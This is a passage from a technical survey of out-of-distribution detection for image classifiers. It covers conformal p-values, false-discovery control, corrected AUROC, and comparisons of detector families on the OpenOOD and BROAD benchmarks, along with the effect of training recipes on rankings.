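OOD scores can also improve the prediction sets on ordinary images. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, adapted several of them to give one value per class and built sets for a CIFAR-10 classifier. At α = 0.005, the average set had 1.85 classes with Mahalanobis distance, 2.44 with softmax, 2.57 with nearest neighbours and 7.15 with ODIN. At α = 0.05, softmax and Mahalanobis were practically tied, at 1.03 and 1.04. All of these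 scores have the same coverage guarantee, so a poor score makes the sets larger without weakening the guarantee.

### The guarantee for one calibration set

The bound on false alarms is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. Any one set can contain unusually few high scores, which makes the threshold too low. If no scores tie, the actual false-alarm rate of a detector follows a Beta distribution,

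false-alarm rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), with ℓ = (n + 1)α rounded down

At α = 0.05, this gives:

| Calibration inputs | Average false-alarm rate | Standard deviation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 99 | 5% | 2.2 points |
| 999 | 5% | 0.7 points |
| 9,999 | 5% | 0.2 points |

Nearly half of all calibration sets of 999 inputs therefore produce a false-alarm rate above 5%. Novello and colleagues tested the formula on about 530,000 house-number images. They divided the images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 and measured each set's false-alarm rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates closely followed the predicted distribution.

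*Testing for outliers with conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2023) introduces calibration-conditional p-values, which have a stronger guarantee than ordinary conformal p-values. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, they are valid for that particular set at every threshold at once. They are larger than the ordinary p-values, so the detector catches fewer shifted inputs.

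This protection requires a moderate increase in the threshold when the calibration set is large. Suppose an operator with 999 calibration inputs wants to be 90% sure that the false-alarm rate at one chosen threshold is at most 5%. Raising the threshold from the 50th-highest calibration score to the 41st-highest is enough, and the average false-alarm rate falls to 4.1%. Protection at every threshold requires a somewhat larger increase. It is worth having when the operator will keep one calibration set for a long time, because the errors of an unlucky set do not average out over later inputs.

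### Testing many inputs at once

A detector that checks 1,000 ordinary inputs at α = 0.05 raises about 50 false alarms. An operator may care more about the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all the inputs flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate at a level q for m inputs:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m.
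3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

With 1,000 inputs and q = 10%, the procedure can flag a single input only if its p-value is at most 1 × 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001. The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the calibration set must have at least 9,999 inputs. With only 999, the smallest p-value is 0.001, so the procedure flags either nothing or at least ten inputs, and it would miss a single shifted input however extreme its score.

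Finding shifts takes much less calibration data when they are common than when they are rare. If 50 of the 1,000 inputs score above the entire calibration set, the limit for the 50th p-value is 0.005, and 199 calibration inputs are enough.

All these p-values share one calibration set, so they are not independent. If the set happens to lack high scores, every p-value is too small at the same time. Bates and colleagues prove that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate under this dependence, on average over calibration sets. In any one batch, the share of false alarms can be higher than 10%.

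Fisher's method tests whether a batch contains anything unusual by adding up −2 log p over its inputs. Its usual threshold assumes that the p-values are independent, but ordinary conformal p-values are not, because they share a calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that the method therefore raises too many false alarms. When the batch is as large as the calibration set, the variance of the sum is about twice what the method assumes, and a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 12%.

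This approach limits the proportion of alarms that are false, which AUROC does not measure. But it can't make a weak score strong. If few shifted inputs score above nearly all the calibration data, Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the false discovery rate low by flagging almost nothing. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) continues this line of work for large collections of inputs.

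### Correcting benchmark results

The same uncertainty affects benchmarks, because they measure false-alarm rates on a limited number of ID images. A standard inequality shows how large the effect can be. With probability at least 1 − δ, every true false-alarm rate is at most the measured rate plus

√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

For δ = 1%, this margin is 1.5 percentage points with 10,000 ID images, 4.8 with 1,000 and 15 with 100. Raising every false-alarm rate by that margin shifts the ROC curve sideways and lowers the AUROC by up to the same amount.

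Novello and colleagues used a tighter correction, based on simulation, to define a conformal AUROC. They recomputed the results of 18 OpenOOD detectors with δ = 1%, using ResNet-18 classifiers. These are the results for near-OOD images:

| Score | CIFAR-10, usual | CIFAR-10, corrected | ImageNet-200, usual | ImageNet-200, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 87.7% | 86.6% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
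| Energy | 86.9% | 85.9% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.7% | 89.7% | 81.8% | 80.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 86.7% | 85.5% | 62.5% | 60.7% |

The correction lowers results by one to two points, nearly the same amount for every score, so it hardly changes their ranking. It also shows that a lead of a few tenths of a point, which is common in this field, is weak evidence that one detector is better than another. On ADBench, a collection of mostly smaller datasets for anomaly detection, the corrections were larger and more varied.

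Novello and colleagues also correct FPR95, with OOD as the positive class, by raising the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged.

A corrected AUROC is more cautious but not necessarily more accurate. The correction accounts only for chance variation in the ID test images. The catch rate is still estimated from a finite sample of OOD images, and the classifier still comes from one or a few training runs. In the *Generative Cross-Entropy* experiments, changing the random seed alone moved an AUROC by about three points, more than the correction did.

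### P-values from neighbour distances

A p-value from feature distances isn't necessarily a conformal one. Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022), in *p-DkNN*, use distances to test whether an image is clearly closer to one class than to the others. At each layer of the network, the method works as follows:

1. Find the k nearest images in a labelled validation set and record their distances and classes.
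2. Use an analysis of variance to test whether the mean distance differs between classes.
3. If it does, compare every pair of classes with a t-test.

The method then corrects for the number of tests, averages the p-values across layers and doubles the result. Doubling keeps the combined p-value valid however strongly the layers depend on each other. For example, two layers with p-values of 0.01 and 0.03 give a combined p-value of 0.04.

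In p-DkNN, a small p-value is evidence for a class, the opposite of its meaning in conformal prediction. The method therefore classifies the image when the smallest p-value is below α and abstains otherwise, which makes it cautious about ambiguous images.

An image can be closer to one class than to another and still be far from both. If an unfamiliar image lies about 100 units from its cat neighbours and 110 from its dog neighbours, and the distances vary little within each group, the t-test strongly favours "cat", even if real cats lie within 5 units of each other. The method therefore also abstains when the image is too far from the chosen class's region.

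The t-tests also assume that the distances are random samples with roughly normal means, which conformal ranks do not require. The k nearest distances are not a random sample, because they are the smallest available. An operator who wants a guaranteed false-alarm rate can instead use the k-th neighbour distance as the score and rank it against the same distance for calibration images.

### Latent distance in molecular simulation

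A study of molecules shows how the same distance can fail inside a conformal interval and still give a useful alarm. Hu, Musielewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Scalable Uncertainty Estimation with Conformal Prediction for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, worked with neural networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms. For each calibration molecule, they divided the size of the prediction error by d, the average latent distance to the nearest training molecules. If q̂ is the conformal quantile of these ratios, the interval for a new molecule is

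predicted energy ± q̂ · d

With a q̂ of 20 millielectronvolts (meV), a molecule at a distance of 4 gets a margin of 80 meV and one at a distance of 14 gets 280 meV.

On molecules from the same source as the calibration data, the 95% conformal intervals contained the true energy 95% of the time. Intervals from an ensemble of four networks, which assumed bell-shaped errors, contained it only 83% of the time. The conformal step also worked with distances between the raw input descriptors, but the 99% intervals were wider, with an average margin of 202 meV compared with 147 meV for latent distance.

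Hu and colleagues then trained and calibrated a model on molecules without fluorine and tested it on molecules with fluorine. The 90% intervals included the true energy for only 26% of the test molecules. The average latent distance rose from 3.78 to 13.85, which made the intervals 3.7 times as wide on average, but the errors grew faster than the distance.

The large distances did show that the molecules were unfamiliar. Hu and colleagues suggest a cut-off at a quantile of the calibration distances, such as the 90th percentile, which clearly separated most fluorine molecules from the others. They call this remedy ad hoc and warn that a suitable cut-off may be hard to choose in advance.

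That cut-off is almost exactly a conformal test with d as the score and α = 0.1, so its false-alarm rate on fluorine-free molecules is predictable, at about 10%. The test gives no such prediction for the catch rate, and molecules containing a different unseen element might lie much closer to the training molecules in latent space.

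## How the families rank on each type of shift

No study seems to have tested every family on the same high-dimensional data. The closest is the first version of OpenOOD (Yang et al., 2022), which compared 35 methods. It included softmax scores, Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and a deep ensemble, but no flows, diffusion models or conformal methods, and it did not test the ensemble on ImageNet.

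An overall comparison therefore has to combine several benchmarks. OpenOOD v1.5 has the most careful tests on new classes. For other shifts, *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called BROAD. *pytorch-ood* (Kirchheim, Langer and Ortmeier, October 2026) describes a software library whose CIFAR-10 script runs 29 detectors on one trained network. A user can adapt the script to another classifier.

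| Benchmark | MSP, ODIN, energy | Deep ensembles | Gaussian scores | Nearest neighbours | Generative densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD (2022) | Yes | Not on ImageNet | Mahalanobis | Yes | No |
| OpenOOD v1.5 | Yes | No | Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis | Yes | No |
| BROAD | Yes | No | Mahalanobis at several depths | No | No |
| pytorch-ood script | Yes | No | Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis, mixture | Yes | No |

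None of the four includes a conformal method, but this matters little for a ranking by AUROC because conformal p-values keep the order of the underlying score. The lack of generative densities is a bigger gap. Zhang and colleagues left them out of OpenOOD v1.5 because they had not yet been shown to work at ImageNet scale and were generally less competitive. Järve and colleagues' diffusion results partly fill this gap because they use OpenOOD's own ResNet-18 classifiers.

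### New classes: OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, with three runs of 100 epochs on each dataset. For ImageNet-1K they used a pretrained ResNet-50. The near-OOD images for each CIFAR classifier come from the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD images show digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

Both ImageNet classifiers are tested on the same OOD datasets. The near-OOD datasets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The far-OOD datasets are iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs.

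Tuned methods use 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images as OOD examples for the CIFAR classifiers and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for the ImageNet ones. These images share no classes with the test images but come from datasets also used in the test. On ImageNet, methods such as ODIN are tuned with OOD examples only from a far-OOD dataset, so their settings may suit far-OOD images better than near-OOD ones.

The table shows AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD images, averaged over the datasets in each group.

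| Score | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet-200 near / far | ImageNet-1K near / far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% / 88.0% | 79.9% / 79.3% | 80.3% / 91.7% | 74.8% / 89.5% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% / 91.1% | 81.1% / 79.7% | 82.9% / 91.1% | 76.5% / 89.6% |
| Energy | 87.6% / 91.2% | 80.9% / 79.8% | 82.5% / 90.9% | 75.9% / 89.5% |
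| Mahalanobis | 84.2% / 89.7% | 58.7% / 69.4% | 61.9% / 74.7% | 55.4% / 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% / 92.2% | 80.2% / 82.9% | 82.6% / 88.1% | 77.0% / 86.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% / 93.0% | 80.2% / 82.4% | 81.6% / 93.2% | 71.1% / 90.2% |

Nearest neighbours lead both CIFAR-10 columns. On ImageNet-1K, they still lead on far-OOD images but are almost six points behind relative Mahalanobis on near-OOD images. MSP is within a point of the best near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K but five points behind the best far-OOD result.

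Plain Mahalanobis distance comes last in all six columns for the larger sets of classes. Relative Mahalanobis distance uses the same features and scores about 20 points higher on near-OOD images, so the features are not the problem. Plain Mahalanobis and ODIN also varied most between training runs on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 1.9 points on near-OOD images. The other scores in the table had standard deviations below half a point.

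ASH has the best post-hoc result on ImageNet-1K. It removes most of a late layer's activations and simplifies the rest before the network computes its logits. Its AUROC was 78.2% for near-OOD images and 95.7% for far-OOD images. On CIFAR-10 it scored only 75.3% and 78.5%, below every score in the table. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere, and the seven scores above support this.

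Group averages can hide large differences between datasets. *RankOOD* (2026) lists the v1.5 results by OOD dataset, although it labels the ImageNet-200 figures "TinyImageNet". On SSB-hard, nearest neighbours score 77.0% and MSP scores 80.4%, while on NINCO the two are practically tied. Nearest neighbours have their largest lead on textures, with 95.3% against 88.4%, and lead by about one point on iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. The far-OOD average is therefore less useful to an operator who expects unfamiliar objects rather than unfamiliar textures.

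### The same scores at a strict threshold

Scores with similar AUROCs can produce very different numbers of false alarms. The next table shows FPR95 for near-OOD images, again as listed in *RankOOD*. Under the v1.5 convention, FPR95 is the share of ordinary images that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 48.2% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
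| ODIN | 76.2% | 57.9% | 66.8% |
| Energy | 61.3% | 55.6% | 60.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 49.9% | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 38.9% | 55.5% | 54.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 34.0% | 61.2% | 60.2% |

On CIFAR-10, MSP and energy are less than half a point apart in AUROC, but energy flags 13 percentage points more of the ordinary images. On CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours and MSP have almost the same AUROC, but nearest neighbours flag six percentage points more of the ordinary images. Relative Mahalanobis has the lowest average of the six.

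Even the best of these scores flags a third of all ordinary images when set to catch nearly every near-OOD image, a higher false-alarm rate than most operators would accept.

### Deep ensembles in the 2022 comparison

Only the 2022 benchmark directly compares deep ensembles with most of the other families. Besides near-OOD and far-OOD tests, Yang and colleagues ran four tests that split the classes of a single dataset. In one, they trained a classifier on six CIFAR-10 classes and used the other four as OOD data. The known and unknown images have the same style and resolution, so a detector has to tell them apart by class.

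| Score | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | Class splits, average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deep ensemble | 90.6% / 93.2% | 82.7% / 80.7% | 86.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.5% / 92.8% | 79.9% / 82.2% | 85.5% |
| MSP | 86.9% / 89.6% | 80.1% / 77.6% | 83.9% |
| ODIN | 77.5% / 81.9% | 79.8% / 78.5% | 81.8% |
| Energy | 87.4% / 88.9% | 71.3% / 68.0% | 85.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.5% / 88.8% | 51.4% / 70.1% | 62.6% |

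The ensemble beat MSP from a single network in every column, by two to four points. It tied with nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it did better than nearest neighbours on near-OOD images but worse on far-OOD images. Training and testing the ensemble on CIFAR-100 took 15,380 seconds, while nearest neighbours took 85 seconds on a network that was already trained. The ensemble also raised classification accuracy from 77.1% to 80.5%.

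These results come from one training run per method, so leads of a few tenths of a point aren't meaningful. At least one entry, the low 2022 result for energy on CIFAR-100, also looks wrong and is best ignored. Energy and the maximum logit are closely related scores, yet the maximum logit got 81.0% and 78.6% in the same experiment, about ten points more than energy. In v1.5 the two are within 0.2 points of each other.

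### Results since OpenOOD v1.5

Papers from 2026 still use the v1.5 tests, but many no longer compare all the families. For example, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) tests nine baselines on the ImageNet-1K datasets described above, including energy, the maximum logit and nearest-neighbour guidance, but not MSP, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance or plain nearest neighbours. The v1.5 figures therefore remain the main basis for comparing the older families.

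*RankOOD* trains a classifier to rank all the classes in a consistent order for each predicted class, and treats an input that breaks the order as OOD. Among images that the classifier labelled "airplane", the probability of getting the ninth class in the order right, given the earlier ones, was 0.92 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.55 for CIFAR-100 images.

Averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, RankOOD's near-OOD AUROC was 85.4%. The best post-hoc score was GEN at 84.4%, followed by temperature scaling and relative Mahalanobis, both at 84.2%, and nearest neighbours at 84.1%. On far-OOD images, RankOOD reached 89.7% and nearest neighbours 89.5%. The paper attributes the gain mainly to the training rather than the new score, since MSP and energy also improved on the retrained networks. But RankOOD trained for 300 to 500 epochs and the v1.5 baselines for 100, so some of its small lead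 may come from longer training.

### Full-spectrum detection

In the tests so far, every in-distribution image looks like the training images. Full-spectrum detection adds images of known classes that look different, and the detector must accept them.

Zhang and colleagues added three datasets to the ordinary ImageNet test images:

- 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, which has 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity
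- ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles
- ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs of the same classes

The OOD images stayed the same. On ImageNet-1K, most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC. MSP's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD images.

The loss is worse than these averages suggest, because nearly half of the accepted-class images are still ordinary. AUROC averages over pairs of images, so

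full-spectrum AUROC = (1 − w) · A_ordinary + w · A_shifted

where w is the share of ID images with a changed appearance, and the two A terms are the AUROCs against ordinary and changed ID images. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images and ImageNet-V2 has 10,000. Together with the 10,000 corrupted images they make up 50,000 of the 95,000 ID images, so w is about 0.53. For MSP to fall to 60.8%, its AUROC against the changed images must be about 47%. When it compares a near-OOD image with a known class in an unfamiliar style, MSP does slightly worse than a coin toss. For far-OOD images the same calculation gives about 61%.

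Some detectors' scores fell less on far-OOD images. GradNorm, the gradient-based score, fell from 90.3% to 83.5%, and SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored template for each class, fell from 90.9% to 83.0%. But both dropped to about 62% on near-OOD images. MOS had the smallest drop on near-OOD images, from 72.9% to 66.2%. It needs its own training, in which the classifier first learns broad groups of classes and then the classes within each group.

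Newer work has not settled which post-hoc method is best here. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested several methods that modify activations, and ASH did best on both ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. *COOkeD* (2025), which combines several classifiers with CLIP, also uses the full-spectrum tests. It adds satellite images and textures with some classes held out, because CLIP's training may have made ordinary photographs too easy for it.

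### Other shifts: BROAD

BROAD, by contrast, rewards detectors for flagging corrupted images. Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue that flagging a badly damaged image can be easier than classifying it correctly. Zhang and colleagues had criticised an earlier pytorch-ood benchmark for rewarding detectors that flag such images. Which side is right depends on what happens to flagged images. Flagging a heavily blurred image is useful if a person then checks it. If the system discards flagged images instead, it loses any that the classifier could still have recognised.

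The in-distribution data are ImageNet-1K photographs, and the benchmark covers five kinds of shift:

- **New classes:** iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O.
- **Adversarial changes:** small alterations, at most 5% of the brightness range for any pixel value, that two standard attacks calculate to fool a classifier. Each attack has one version aimed at a ResNet-50 and one aimed at a vision transformer (ViT), and both networks face both versions.
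- **Synthetic images:** pictures of the ImageNet classes from BigGAN and Stable Diffusion, with 25 per class from each.
- **Corruptions:** blur, noise, snow and changed brightness, all at the highest severity.
- **Multiple objects:** 2,000 photographs that each show at least two ImageNet classes prominently, so that no single label is right.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues used no OOD images for tuning. They gave ODIN its usual settings, which other researchers had chosen on new-class data, and averaged the Mahalanobis distances from different layers with equal weights. These are the AUROCs for the ViT:

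| Score | New classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corruptions | Multiple objects | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 90.6% | 58.5% | 64.8% | 78.6% | 71.9% | 72.9% |
| ODIN | 91.7% | 52.3% | 62.7% | 79.7% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| Energy | 95.5% | 59.7% | 65.9% | 83.8% | 71.3% | 75.3% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4% | 74.8% | 69.0% | 83.3% | 63.4% | 77.6% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2% | 85.6% | 72.5% | 95.6% | 26.1% | 73.8% |

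The last-layer Mahalanobis distance is the best single score both on average and on new classes. Adding the earlier layers makes it much better at detecting adversarial changes and corruptions, but worse on new classes and extremely poor on multiple objects. MSP and energy do comparatively well on multiple objects, as expected, since they react when two classes have similarly high outputs or neither stands out.

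BROAD includes neither deep ensembles nor nearest neighbours, so it doesn't show how they rank on any of these shifts. *OpenOOD v1.5* includes nearest neighbours but treats corrupted images as acceptable. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests the post-hoc methods in OpenOOD on covariate shifts from both benchmarks, keeping the settings tuned on new classes. The paper describes this as the first comprehensive comparison of its kind and reports that its own method, which learns how to reshape features, also works on those shifts.

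### What the BROAD averages combine

At least for MSP, corrupted images are easier to detect when the corruption does more harm to the classifier. With the ViT, MSP had an AUROC of 88.8% on blurred images, where the classifier's accuracy was 42%, but only 62.8% on images with changed brightness, where accuracy was 76%. The all-layer Mahalanobis distance reached 99.7% on blur and 86.3% on brightness. It responds to the altered appearance even when the classifier still recognises most of the images, which would be a drawback in a full-spectrum test.

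However, early layers are unreliable on their own. A Mahalanobis distance computed only after the ViT's first block had an AUROC of 7.0% on snow and 15.4% on brightness, so it usually scored those images as more ordinary than clean ones.

The two sources of synthetic images also gave different results. The all-layer Mahalanobis distance detected Stable Diffusion images with an AUROC of 90.8% but BigGAN images with only 54.1%. DICE, which drops the less important weights in the final layer, did better on BigGAN (86.3%) than on Stable Diffusion (69.4%). The ViT recognised 86% of the BigGAN images but only 56% of the Stable Diffusion ones, so some of the Stable Diffusion images may have looked unusual because of their content rather than because they were synthetic. Both generators are old, so these results are poor evidence about images from current ones.

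Guille-Escuret and colleagues also tested how well detectors separate misclassified images from correctly classified ordinary ones. For errors on corrupted images, MSP scored 95.8% with the ViT and all-layer Mahalanobis scored 99.1%. For errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs, MSP scored 89.2% and all-layer Mahalanobis 54.9%, little better than chance. An operator who switches from MSP to a feature distance to catch corrupted images would therefore lose most of the warning about errors on ordinary ones, unless they run both scores.

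### Results below 50%

An AUROC below 50%, like that of pixel likelihoods on house numbers, means that a detector ranks most pairs in the wrong order. With the ViT, the all-layer Mahalanobis distance gives a photograph with several objects a higher score than an ordinary one in only 26.1% of pairs. The score reflects a real difference between the two kinds of photograph, but it usually rates the ones with several objects as more ordinary.

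Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on multiple objects to 73.9%, but lower it to about 11% on new classes and 4% on corruptions. An operator who doesn't know which shift will occur can't decide in advance whether to reverse the score.

The multiple objects seem to cause the reversal. Guille-Escuret and colleagues built a control set from the same collection of photographs, with only one of the chosen ImageNet classes in each image. On this set the all-layer distance had an AUROC of 46.7%, close to chance. They do not explain why several objects would make the features look more typical. A mixture of objects may pull the features towards the middle of the training data, but the benchmark does not test this.

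The cause is clearer for adversarial images. One of the attacks, projected gradient descent, alters the pixels in 40 small steps, each of which increases the classifier's error. Against the ViT, it cut accuracy to 0.5% and left the network very confident in its wrong answers. On these images, MSP had an AUROC of 26.6% and ODIN 11.9%, while both versions of the Mahalanobis distance reached 78.5%. When the same attack targeted the ResNet-50, MSP's AUROC on the ViT was 61.6%. MSP's adversarial average of 58.5% combines these cases, so it describes neither well.

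The Mahalanobis result is not evidence that the detector would withstand attacks designed to evade it. Guille-Escuret and colleagues note that attackers have beaten earlier detectors by including the detector in the attack's objective, and none of the attacks in BROAD does this.

ImageNet-O, the set of images chosen to make a ResNet confident, produces a similar reversal on new classes. With the ResNet-50, MSP has an AUROC of 28.6% on it in BROAD. The pytorch-ood documentation also lists 28.6%. This one dataset changes the ranking of the families on the ResNet-50:

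| Score, ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 88.3% | 84.9% | 28.6% | 67.3% |
| Energy | 90.6% | 89.0% | 41.8% | 73.8% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 63.2% | 69.3% | 84.5% | 72.3% |

Mahalanobis beats MSP by five points on average, but without ImageNet-O, MSP would lead by 20. Zhang and colleagues left ImageNet-O out of v1.5 because it is biased against MSP, and a newer pytorch-ood benchmark uses the five OOD datasets from v1.5 instead. ImageNet-O still shows that confident errors exist, but an average that gives it a third of the weight is a poor guide to performance on ordinary new classes.

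### A mixture over several scores

Since each score misses different shifts, Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined eight scores. They represented each image as a vector of its eight scores and fitted a Gaussian mixture to these vectors, which are far easier to model than thousands of features. A new image's combined score is the density of its vector under this mixture, and a low density indicates that the image is OOD.

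They chose the scores without OOD data. When two scores were highly correlated on ordinary images, they kept the one that better detected the classifier's mistakes. They fitted the mixture to correctly classified images from a held-out set of 45,000, because misclassified images have unusual scores even when in-distribution.

The mixture can detect unusual combinations as well as extreme values. Suppose two scores, each with mean 0 and variance 1, have a correlation of 0.9 on ordinary images. An image that scores 1.5 on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2.4, which is unremarkable. An image that scores 1.5 on one and −1.5 on the other has a squared distance of 45, although neither value is unusual by itself. The mixture can also flag a score that is unusually low. This may help with images that contain multiple objects, where the all-layer Mahalanobis distance is misleadingly small.

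On the ViT, the mixture's average AUROC was 84.4%, compared with 77.6% for the best single score. It scored 95.0% on new classes, 82.7% on adversarial changes, 78.5% on synthetic images, 92.8% on corruptions and 73.3% on multiple objects. A specialised score beat it on three of the five types of shift, but the mixture did not do very badly on any of them.

The gain was much smaller on the ResNet-50, where a mixture of a slightly different set of scores was compared with SHE:

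| Score, ResNet-50 | New classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corruptions | Multiple objects | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SHE | 76.7% | 68.4% | 63.9% | 89.8% | 60.9% | 71.9% |
| Mixture | 80.4% | 75.2% | 62.4% | 90.6% | 60.8% | 73.9% |

The paper's text reports an improvement of 4.04 points over the best single score, but its results show 1.94. The larger number matches the gap to ReAct, which caps large activations and averaged 69.8%. On multiple objects, plain MSP beat the mixture, 67.5% to 60.8%.

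On the ViT, a single Gaussian over the scores gives most of the benefit. In a separate comparison, it averaged 82.9%, while a mixture of ten components averaged 83.7% and one of twenty averaged 81.8%. On the ResNet-50, a single Gaussian averaged 71.9%, no better than SHE.

The full method, which computes eight scores, takes about 11.5 times as long as ordinary classification on the ViT and 10.9 times as long on the ResNet-50. A faster version uses only MSP, the maximum logit, energy and the two Mahalanobis distances, and adds 25% to the running time on the ViT and 19% on the ResNet-50. It averaged 82.7% on the ViT, keeping about three quarters of the full method's gain. On the ResNet-50 it averaged 72.3%, an improvement over SHE alone that hardly justifies the extra computation.

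### Where each family lags

The table lists each family's weakest results on images and the main gaps in the evidence. The families' ranking changes with the network and its training, and can differ on medical and tabular data.

| Family | Where it lags | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Far-OOD images on ImageNet-1K; confident errors, including adversarial ones | None of the main shifts |
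| ODIN | Near-OOD images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200; adversarial changes | Settings suited to an unknown shift |
| Maximum logit and energy | Near-OOD images on CIFAR-10 at a strict threshold; adversarial changes | None of the main shifts |
| Deep ensembles | Far-OOD images on CIFAR-100, behind nearest neighbours | All BROAD shifts; ImageNet results from OpenOOD |
| Mahalanobis distance | New classes on ResNets with 100 or more classes; multiple objects | Attacks that take the detector into account |
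| Relative Mahalanobis | Far-OOD images on ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | All BROAD shifts |
| Nearest neighbours | Near-OOD images on ImageNet-1K, especially with many similar classes | All BROAD shifts |
| Generative densities | House numbers when computed from pixels; near-OOD images on ImageNet-200 when computed from features | Both OpenOOD versions and BROAD |
| Conformal methods | Wherever the underlying score lags | No separate ranking needed |

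## Why the ranking changes with the trained model

Plain Mahalanobis distance came last among the main scores on OpenOOD's ImageNet ResNets, but its last-layer version was the best single score on BROAD's vision transformer. The networks differ in both architecture and training, so we can't tell from these results which difference matters. Researchers have since varied the training recipe alone, and then the architecture and training data too. Others argue that the rankings are unstable because a classifier never learns what OOD detection requires.

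### One architecture, 56 training recipes

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. Their eight OOD datasets were the five from OpenOOD v1.5, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures. They retuned the detectors' settings for each network, so settings left over from an older recipe can't explain the results.

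The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* lists every network. These are some of them, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and datasets:

| Training recipe | Classification accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adversarial training, strongest setting | 54.6% | 70.6% |
| Adversarial training, moderate setting | 70.5% | 86.0% |
| Original ResNet-50 recipe | 76.2% | 89.1% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
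| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% |

Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, lowers the network's accuracy on ordinary images. Among networks with accuracy up to that of the original recipe, the more accurate ones tended to detect OOD images better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Among networks with higher accuracy than that, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. The most accurate of the 56 networks had the second-lowest average AUROC.

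Earlier studies reported that better classifiers are also better detectors, but Krumpl and colleagues point out that those studies mixed architectures and mostly used MSP or a few other simple scores. The negative correlation they found themselves is too weak to show that better classifiers are worse detectors. Models trained with AugMix and MixUp had almost identical accuracy, but their AUROCs differed by more than five points, so the training recipe affects detection even when accuracy barely changes. Calibration error was not a useful guide to AUROC either, as the overall correlation between them was −0.17.

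Krumpl and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The kind of OOD image accounted for 34%, the network for 10%, the detector for 7%, and the interaction between network and detector for 21%. For example, if one detector scores 90% on network A and 80% on network B, while another scores 80% on A and 90% on B, both detectors average 85% and so do both networks, so all the variation comes from the pairing. When they left out near-OOD images, on which most detectors struggle, the interaction's share rose to about a third.

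No detector was best on every network. SCALE, which rescales a late layer's activations, had the best average rank at 5.2 out of 21. GRAM, which uses statistics of the activations at several depths, averaged 6.5, and their confidence intervals overlap. SCALE, ASH and ReAct, which all modify activations, did their best or nearly their best on the original recipe, which researchers usually use to develop detectors. GRAM varied less, scoring an average of 1.7 points lower on the other recipes than on the original.

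### How a recipe changes the features

MixUp trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions, such as 60% dog and 40% cat. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels in the same way. TorchVision 2 combines both with several other techniques, including label smoothing, which shifts a little of each label's probability to the other classes. All three penalise extreme confidence, which discourages the large logits that some detectors rely on.

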